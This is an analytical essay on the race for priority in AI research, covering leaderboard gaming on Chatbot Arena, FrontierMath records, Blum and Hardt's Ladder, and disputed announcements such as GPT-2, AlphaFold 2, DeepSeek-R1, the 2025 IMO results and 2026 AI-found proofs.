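A team holds a record only until another team scores higher, whereas whoever discovers something first will always have been first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, on 14 November 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and a newer Gemini took it back the next day.

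In the timing model, the risk of waiting therefore depends on how far ahead a team is. Suppose that rivals raise the record once every three months on average, and that half of these improvements are larger than two points. A team with an unpublished score two points above the record then has a one-in-six risk per month of losing its claim (λ = 1/6). For a team with a larger lead, which only one improvement in ten would beat, λ is 1/30. If extra time improves the paper as before but leaves the score unchanged, the best wait under the strict priority rule is 1.2 months for the team with the smaller lead and 5.1 months for the team with the larger one. Competition for records therefore puts the most time pressure on teams with the smallest advances.

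### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI created with professional mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, typically by doing a few weeks of research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved.

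| Model | Developer | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | – | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

These are at least six new records in fourteen months, so a record lasted less than two and a half months on average. Some of the leads were tiny. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a newsletter post, reports that GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 48 problems, one problem is worth about two percentage points, and a score of 13% has a standard error of about five points.

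The total changes from 48 to 41 because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count toward the score. A model in 2025 could have lost points on as many as 19 faulty problems, but this can't explain much of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had lost points on every faulty problem, it would have scored only about 10% on the others.

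The testers were also in a hurry. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, eight of the 48 problems had network errors or timeouts. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI sent such problems straight to scoring because the evaluation was "highly time-sensitive", and that they usually scored zero. Grok 4 scored 2% overall. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the testers typed the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro into the ChatGPT website by hand because their software kept timing out.

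OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions. The scores show no sign that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not have.

These records are better evidence about companies than about individual researchers. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its release, so the record was ready for the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the later record holder, gives the FrontierMath score in its second paragraph and later lists rival models' scores beside it. A company that wants customers would publish a record on launch day even if none of its researchers cared about credit. A student who reports a record on a smaller benchmark in a conference paper has more to gain personally.

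### Who sets records, and on what

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the papers that reported them. Groups were most likely to improve on the state of the art if they spanned several institutions, included both universities and companies, or worked repeatedly on the same benchmark. A student working alone can still set a record, but usually competes with teams that have set records before.

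A few institutions also strongly influence which records exist. In 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, Koch and colleagues found that researchers working on the same task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, adds that it is hard for new benchmarks to gain a following because researchers already cite the old ones.

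Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace benchmark-driven research to the late 1980s. After earlier research disappointed its funders, the US government began to ask for measurable progress on fixed tasks. Benchmarks made it easy for newcomers to contribute and for funders to see improvement. They also gave researchers little reason to explore methods that would score badly at first, which Koch and Peterson think helped narrow the field to ever-larger deep learning models.

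Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that a new state of the art on an established benchmark brings widespread recognition. They found that a large fraction of 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing quickly approached saturation, where scores are so near the maximum that little improvement is possible. Researchers who want a record on one of these benchmarks therefore have limited time to set it.

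Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) point out in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* that leaderboards reward only a rise in rank, while users benefit from any gain in accuracy and from models that are small, fast, fair or cheap to run. A researcher can therefore earn credit by adding a tenth of a point at ten times the computing cost, while a colleague who almost matches the record at a tenth of the cost earns none.

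Church and Kordoni (2022) object to "SOTA-chasing", the pursuit of state-of-the-art results. They blame it on poor reviewing and a lack of leadership in the field, and argue that it crowds out collaboration with other disciplines. They also worry that claims of superhuman performance raise expectations the systems can't meet, which could lead funders to withdraw as they did in the 1980s.

Both critiques are about what researchers choose to work on, and neither measures how quickly they publish. But if only rank counts, a lead of a tenth of a point is worth as much as a lead of ten points, and a rival can overtake the smaller lead much sooner. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposal that leaderboards also report size, speed and energy use might therefore reduce the rush to publish, since a team that lost first place could still get credit for an efficient model.

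### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Researchers can also move up a leaderboard without building a better model. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists gaming and selective reporting among the practices that chasing records encourages. Singh and colleagues studied both on Chatbot Arena, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

Arena shows a visitor's question to two anonymous models, and the visitor votes for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

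P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under false names and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had ten, and university laboratories had none.

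Companies also collected visitors' questions, which are useful for training. Google received an estimated 19% of the data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 models with public weights together received 30%. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training versions of a model on different mixtures. When 70% of the training examples came from Arena, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a fixed test built from Arena questions, compared with 23.5% when none did. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

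Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. This is a clear example of selective reporting, but it is weak evidence about any researcher's wish for credit, because Meta wanted developers to adopt its model.

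Arena disputed much of the study. It said it had published its testing rules in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had helped Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs eight of the study's 13 authors, to test nine unreleased models in 2025. Arena also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, and so did not measure gains on Arena itself.

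Arena had first defended its policy by pointing out that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison found this defense disappointing, because a company that can test dozens of models and release the one that scores best still chooses which score the public sees.

### The best of 27

How much a company gains this way depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose it tests N equally good variants with true score R, and each measured score differs from R by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the company publishes only the highest, its expected score is

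E[highest] = R + c(N) × σ,

where c(N) depends only on the number of variants. For normally distributed errors, c is 0 for one variant, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of 27 equally good variants will thus score about two standard deviations above its true level, on average, without being any better than the rest.

If a model faces evenly matched opponents of known strength and ties are ignored, its σ after v votes is about 347/√v points. Arena used to announce a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. By this formula, σ is 7.8 points at that threshold.

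| Variants tested | Standard deviations above true score | Expected inflation at 2,000 votes | After 8,000 more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points | 2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 points | 3 points |

The values in the last column are small because the new votes played no part in the selection and dilute the lucky votes that did. Arena made the same point in its reply and estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, compared with 14 from the formula. Singh and colleagues had simulated a larger effect, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which Singh and colleagues had chosen.

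The researchers also tested this on the live Arena site by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. Arena was right that the gap was within the noise, but a company that could publish either score would still have moved up four places by choosing the higher one.

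In practice, the variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the best scorer of 27 will appear about 34 points better than the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck, which fades as new votes arrive, and the other 27 are real. Arena regards the real gain as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues regard it as unfair to a rival with only one attempt. The gain also reflects what Arena's visitors like, which may not be what other users need.

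Both sides can therefore be right about the noise and still disagree about the leaderboard. Timing matters most for credit, because the inflation is greatest when the score is new and reporters and customers are paying attention, and a later correction gets much less notice. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues proposed a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of three variants at a time. That limit would cut the expected inflation from 16 points to 7.

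### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives participants less random error to exploit. It was meant for competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where participants see the test questions but not the answers. Participants can submit answers and receive a score as many times as the rules allow.

An ordinary leaderboard lets participants climb without learning anything. Suppose the hidden answers are 4,000 zeros and ones. A participant submits 500 random lists of guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list will get about 58% of the 4,000 answers right, but only 50% on new questions.

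The Ladder prevents most of this by reporting a new score only when it is better by a set margin, which Blum and Hardt call η. The score is an error rate, so lower is better.

1. The leaderboard stores the participant's best reported error rate so far.
2. It calculates the error rate of the new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If the new rate is lower than the stored one by more than η, the leaderboard rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, stores it and reports it.
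4. Otherwise it reports the old rate again.

If the stored rate is 20% and η is one percentage point, submissions with 19.6% and 25% errors both get the reply "20%", so the participant can't tell which had fewer errors. A submission with 18.7% errors gets the reply "19%". Random lists rarely beat the stored rate by the required margin, and each success makes the next less likely.

Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n hidden answers, the Ladder's error is at most a constant times (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the ordinary system, an attacker can make the error grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary error by ten but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26.

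Organizers may not know what margin to choose, so a second version sets it automatically at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the new submission's errors and the old one's. If two models disagree on 4% of 10,000 questions, s is about 0.2 and the new model has to be better by 0.2 percentage points. Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant.

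The Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a company entered 27 variants from separate accounts, the test set would need 27 times as many hidden answers to give the same guarantee.

The same principle could also reduce haste on a public leaderboard. If teams had to beat the record by a clear margin, small improvements by rivals would no longer take it away, which would lower λ for the record holder. A team only slightly ahead of the record could not claim it yet and would have a reason to keep working. Blum and Hardt raise the related question of whether the Ladder would lead to better submissions, but they had not tried it in a live contest.

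### Whether records measure real progress

If years of competition had mainly taught researchers the quirks of a few test sets, their record-setting models would score much worse on new test data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using two image benchmarks that the field had reused for about a decade. They collected new photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them.

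Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and 11 to 14 on the other. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. Overfitting would instead have made the newest record holders lose the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

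The Ladder may help explain why. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues more broadly that benchmarks must "in some sense" have worked, because the field advanced by competing on public tests even though researchers broke the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away.

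This is strong evidence that records on those image benchmarks reflected real improvements. It is weaker evidence about current language models, which may have seen test questions in their training data, and it doesn't apply when a company chooses which of dozens of private scores to publish. A reliable ranking also doesn't mean that researchers published at a sensible time, because a real improvement can be published before anyone has thought about its consequences.

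### A score or a method

A leaderboard can record who is ahead without revealing how they did it. In the contests that Blum and Hardt studied, a submission was a list of answers. FrontierMath grades only a model's final answer, so a score doesn't show whether the model solved a problem as a mathematician would. According to QbitAI, the person who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. OpenAI's announcement gives dozens of scores but attributes the model to "years of research and big bets" in three broad areas of training, a description that wouldn't help a rival reproduce it.

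In Banerjee and colleagues' example of a sharing model, where two steps earn R₁ and R₂, publishing the first step is worth R₁ + R₂/2 in expected credit and keeping it secret is worth R₁/3 + 2R₂/3. A leaderboard adds the option of announcing a record score without the method. A researcher who does this collects R₁ immediately and keeps her head start on the second step, which gives her a two-in-three chance of R₂. Her expected credit is R₁ + 2R₂/3, more than either alternative.

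The calculation assumes that colleagues give full credit for a score alone and that news of the record doesn't help the rival. Where both are roughly true, researchers pursuing records benefit most from announcing the score at once and hiding the method for as long as possible. Researchers who need a conference paper still have to describe what they did, and the results that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues collected all came with papers. Organizers can also make credit conditional on disclosing the method, as Netflix did by requiring prizewinners to publish a description of theirs.

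When a capability is dangerous, publishing a score without the method might be a fairly good outcome. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Reporting the score warned defenders without giving attackers a method to copy.

Public scores also let outsiders follow the field's progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses the index to compare Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored higher overall, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. A reader who saw only the records in a launch announcement could easily miss that weakness.

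A fixed benchmark also records failures, which announcements usually leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions to open mathematics problems "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the models attempted. They gave five models the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. Solutions had to be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none.

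Outsiders can compare scores only if they know how each test was run. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The company's announcement gives the 99.9% score in the second paragraph and mentions the software in a footnote.

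## Model releases made under competition, 2019 to 2025

In a few cases, rival teams reached the same result, or said they had, and some of those involved publicly explained their timing. A desire for credit, commercial motives, a belief in openness and coincidence could all explain the timing.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word on eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced it on 14 February 2019, together with a paper and record scores on several benchmarks. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. OpenAI released the weights of a much smaller version but withheld the other versions, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It expected that others could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit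 how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Paper, scores and the 124-million-parameter model | |
| May | 355-million-parameter model | University of Washington and Allen Institute researchers presented a similar model, GROVER, but withheld its large versions |
| June | | Connor Leahy announced that he would release a copy of the full model, then decided not to |
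| August | 774-million-parameter model | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
| November | 1.5-billion-parameter model | |

The nine-month delay took little credit away from OpenAI's researchers, because their paper and scores had established their priority on the first day. It affected only what other people could do with the model.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Some claimed that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to get media attention. Attention was useful to OpenAI, which advertised for staff in the same announcement and set up a for-profit arm a month later. But attention would have been just as useful if OpenAI sincerely feared misuse, so its usefulness doesn't show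 which motive was stronger.

Leahy was a student at the Technical University of Munich. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on his copy, and Google gave him free computing time. On 6 June, he published a long post explaining his plan to release the model and asking readers to talk him out of it. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers didn't change his mind, but talking to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did. On 13 June, he announced that he would keep the model to himself. He now argued that someone would eventually build something dangerous, and that the field needed to be in the habit of respecting safety concerns before then. He also described the pressure against such a habit: "Your career can depend on being the first to publish a result".

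By then Leahy knew that his copy was worse than the smallest model OpenAI had released. In an *Addendum* he admitted to several beginner's mistakes, such as letting his training and test data mix. Withholding the model therefore kept nothing dangerous from anyone, and Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic. Some readers suspected that a principled refusal earned him more respect than releasing a poor model would have. Leahy answered that the model's poor quality had, if anything, tempted him to release it, since it removed most of the safety objections. If those readers were right, people can also earn credit for withholding a model, as long as others know they did.

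Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of training their copy of GPT-2 at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Gokaslan, Cohen and their colleagues argued that so many people could do the same that OpenAI's delay offered little protection, and that the best tools for detecting machine-written text were models of this kind. They also wanted others to be able to build on their work. None of these arguments for openness depends on being first, but the two students did gain from being first, since a second public copy would have attracted much less notice.

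Their release came a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's decision kept a full-size model from the public for about six months rather than the nine OpenAI took to release its own. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that by then anyone could train a comparable model for around $20.

There is little sign that Gokaslan and Cohen's copy hurried OpenAI, which had said before they published that it planned to release the full model within a few months. When it did so in November, it said it had kept to its plan even though others had released larger models since August. OpenAI did take rivals into account when deciding what was worth withholding. In the May update to its announcement, it listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors it had considered, and said that many groups could already train a model like the one it was about to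 release.

OpenAI also said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. By the end of that month, the public record included one team that had published its replication and one student who had refused to, but not the several groups that had said nothing. Those groups may have worried about misuse, had commercial reasons for silence, or seen no credit in coming second. Even OpenAI found it hard to learn what others were doing. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that they were "largely unable" to find out how replication efforts stood. Gokaslan and colleagues, meanwhile, had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team without success.

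Every collection of public case reports overrepresents teams that hurried, because a team that waits quietly leaves no date to study. These cases can show that a rival changed a team's plans, but not how often this happens.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Every two years, biologists hold a contest called CASP for computer programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The organizers choose proteins whose structures other laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 Google's DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, which had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. For many proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results. The organizers announced the results on 30 November, and DeepMind outlined its method at the contest's conference that week. DeepMind said it was preparing a paper, but it released no code, and the outline left out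 too much for others to rebuild the system.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed RoseTTAFold, a protein structure prediction program, starting from the ideas in DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold 2. The laboratory posted a preprint in mid-June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but more accurate than every other program. A few days later Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that a full AlphaFold 2 paper was under review and that open-source code would come with it. On 15 July, *Nature* published the AlphaFold 2 paper and *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper, and the code for both was freely available.

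DeepMind had already decided to disclose its method when Baker's preprint appeared in June, since *Nature* had received DeepMind's paper on 11 May. The preprint may have influenced DeepMind's promise to release code, which it had not made in December, or may have led the journal to move faster. But the preprint was probably much less important than a reader would infer from knowing only that it appeared in June and DeepMind's paper in July.

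DeepMind's researchers had little reason to hurry to publish their method for the sake of credit, because the contest had already certified that they were first. The main reward didn't depend on who published a full method first, either. Baker's laboratory published one a month before DeepMind, but the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry honored Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for predicting protein structures. Baker shared the prize for designing new proteins. DeepMind's December results would not have met Vale and Hyman's standard for a priority claim, which requires a full method.

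DeepMind also had a possible commercial reason for caution. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced a drug-discovery business based on this work in November 2021, and the first license for AlphaFold 2's weights allowed only non-commercial use. Baker's laboratory needed an accurate prediction program for its own research on protein design, so it would have had a reason to build one even without credit.

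### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI published o1's scores and a chart showing that they rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. It didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Its stated reasons for hiding the reasoning included competitive advantage, users' experience, and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble.

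On 20 January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released a paper on how to build a reasoning model. DeepSeek's paper described DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot AI's described Kimi k1.5. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, k1.5 scored 77.5% and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%.

The two methods had much in common. Both companies gave the model problems with checkable answers, let it attempt each one several times, and rewarded the attempts that ended in a correct answer. DeepSeek turned the rewards into a training signal with the formula

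Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and the group is all the attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times, and four attempts are right and earn 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. Moonshot also compared each attempt with the group's average. Both companies found that they could do without more elaborate techniques that many researchers had expected to need, such as a search through a tree of possible next steps or a second model to grade each step.

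This was a multiple discovery that OpenAI helped to cause. Every other laboratory learned from its announcement that the approach worked, and its chart suggested where to put their computing power. Two companies then worked out the undisclosed method within about four months of the announcement, so OpenAI's secrecy protected it for only that long.

DeepSeek and Moonshot's shared release date is weaker evidence of a race. Companies had a reason to finish before Chinese New Year, which fell on 29 January. If each had picked a day at random from the last ten working days before the holiday, they would have matched one time in ten. One of them could also have had its paper ready and posted it when it saw the other's. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November, so Moonshot knew it had a rival.

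DeepSeek disclosed more than Moonshot. It released R1's weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but it did not release the training data. Moonshot published its method but not its weights. A wish to be first with the method could explain why both companies published papers, but it can't explain why DeepSeek also released the weights.

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described open source as more a matter of culture than of business, and said that it earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people. His reasons combine a belief in openness with a wish for credit and an employer's interest in recruiting. Liang was speaking for the company, and its researchers' motives are harder to know. The R1 paper has nearly 200 authors, most of whom could expect only a small share of the credit.

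OpenAI responded within weeks. At the end of January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In February it began showing users a more detailed summary of its models' reasoning, and in August it released the weights of two reasoning models. Customers could now get a comparable model for free, so commercial pressure explains these steps well enough without scientific credit.

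### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. AI companies had wanted for years to build a model that could reach a gold-medal score. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached one with unreleased models that solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Sîrbu (2026) reports in *Premieră* that two models earned full marks a year later.

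The IMO had arranged to work with some AI companies for the first time. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, IMO judges certified those companies' results and asked them to publish on 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind was one of the companies. OpenAI, which was not part of the arrangement, had three former medalists grade its model's proofs.

OpenAI announced its score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July, in a post by its researcher Alexander Wei. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the contest's volunteer graders, complains that the news came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner that followed, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

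Google DeepMind had planned to wait until 28 July to announce its International Math Olympiad (IMO) result, but announced it on Monday 21 July. The news report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* attributes the change to OpenAI's post, and says that Harmonic, another company that had cooperated with the IMO, intended to keep to the original date. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, told Reuters that the contest had allowed the cooperating companies to publish on the Monday. This is the clearest case here of a rival's announcement bringing a disclosure forward, because the original date was on record before the rival acted.

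The two companies described the organizers' wishes differently. Hassabis said that DeepMind had respected the IMO Board's request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had posted after the ceremony ended, at about 6 p.m. local time. Both accounts can be true, because the request to wait until 28 July went to the companies that were cooperating, and Brown had spoken to one person. Brown also said that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language.

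OpenAI may not have known about the later date, which would explain why it felt free to announce that evening but not why it was in a hurry. It had nothing to sell yet, and Euronews (2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with this level of ability "for many months". The announcement was more likely aimed at investors than customers. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interviewer from the investment firm remembers that an IMO gold medal was on the slides when Altman pitched to the firm in 2021.

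Credit is also a plausible motive. Scientific American reports that the project had begun only a few months earlier with a team of three, so each member stood to gain much personal recognition. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that OpenAI published first, although only Google had officially entered. Because the two teams had identical scores, the publication date was one of the few things that could separate them. But a company that wanted headlines and a researcher who wanted to be first would both have posted that evening, and nothing either side said distinguishes the two motives.

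The contest made a close finish likely because every company received the problems in the same week and grading a handful of proofs takes days. Since λ in the timing model was therefore very high, and more work would not have improved the score, a team had almost nothing to gain by waiting except official certification.

Certification had some value, but less than it may have seemed. In Google DeepMind (2025), Dolinar confirms the company's score and praises the clarity of its solutions. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used and whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao also pointed out that a team that tries the problems and fails can withdraw without anyone knowing it took part.

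Announcing the score a week early mostly hurt the students, who had to share the attention, and the organizers. It gave attackers no advantage. That same month, a committee discussing AI companies at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a similar contest for young programmers, heard about the "immense backlash" at the IMO, according to minutes published by IOI (2025). The voluntary embargo had held only until a company outside it published, a weakness it shared with ACL's embargo on preprints.

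### The October 2025 Erdős claim

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, the researchers Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used GPT-5 to search the mathematical literature for work on these problems. Sellke reported that they had found solutions to ten that the website listed as open, and partial results on eleven more.

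Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The website listed a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, acknowledged that the solutions already existed but said that finding them was still useful because searching the literature is hard.

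Nobody had held anything back in this case, and no rival was known to be close to the same result. The claim was hasty, because one message to Bloom, or a look at the papers GPT-5 had found, would have shown that the problems were already solved. The error also grew as the news spread beyond the people who had done the work. Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil's wording was inaccurate. Weil had no discovery to protect but did have a company to promote, so commercial interest explains his post better than a researcher's wish for priority does. An honest misreading also explains it, and the wish for good news may have made the misreading easier.

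The correction came quickly because Bloom knew the problems well and the claim was public and specific. A vaguer claim, or one about a system that outsiders could not examine, might have stood for much longer. The correction had little lasting effect on what people believed AI could do, because within months an AI settled an 80-year-old Erdős question. The question was how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, and the mathematician Noga Alon called the AI's answer a "spectacular solution" (The Washington Post, 2026).

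## The 2026 races to announce AI-found proofs

By the summer of 2026, mathematicians were using AI models, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, to find proofs in many areas. They often had the models write the proofs in Lean too, so that a computer could check each step. A team could then be confident that a result was right long before anyone could explain it clearly. Races over two famous problems followed that autumn, and in both there is evidence of what the researchers had planned before they heard of a rival.

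### The Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. An OpenAI model proved that they can by showing that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time although its energy stays finite. Twelve hours before OpenAI announced this, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

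Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023, those two had shown that the Euler equations can break down under an irregular force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent most of a year trying to close that gap with help from both companies' models, and made little progress until mid-August.

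| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Found their Euler proof | |
| 22 August | Finished checking it in Lean and began rewriting it for readers | |
| 28 August | | Began training a new model |
| 1 September | | Heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster told OpenAI that the pair would post their work shortly | |
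| 5 September | | The model found its Navier–Stokes proof |
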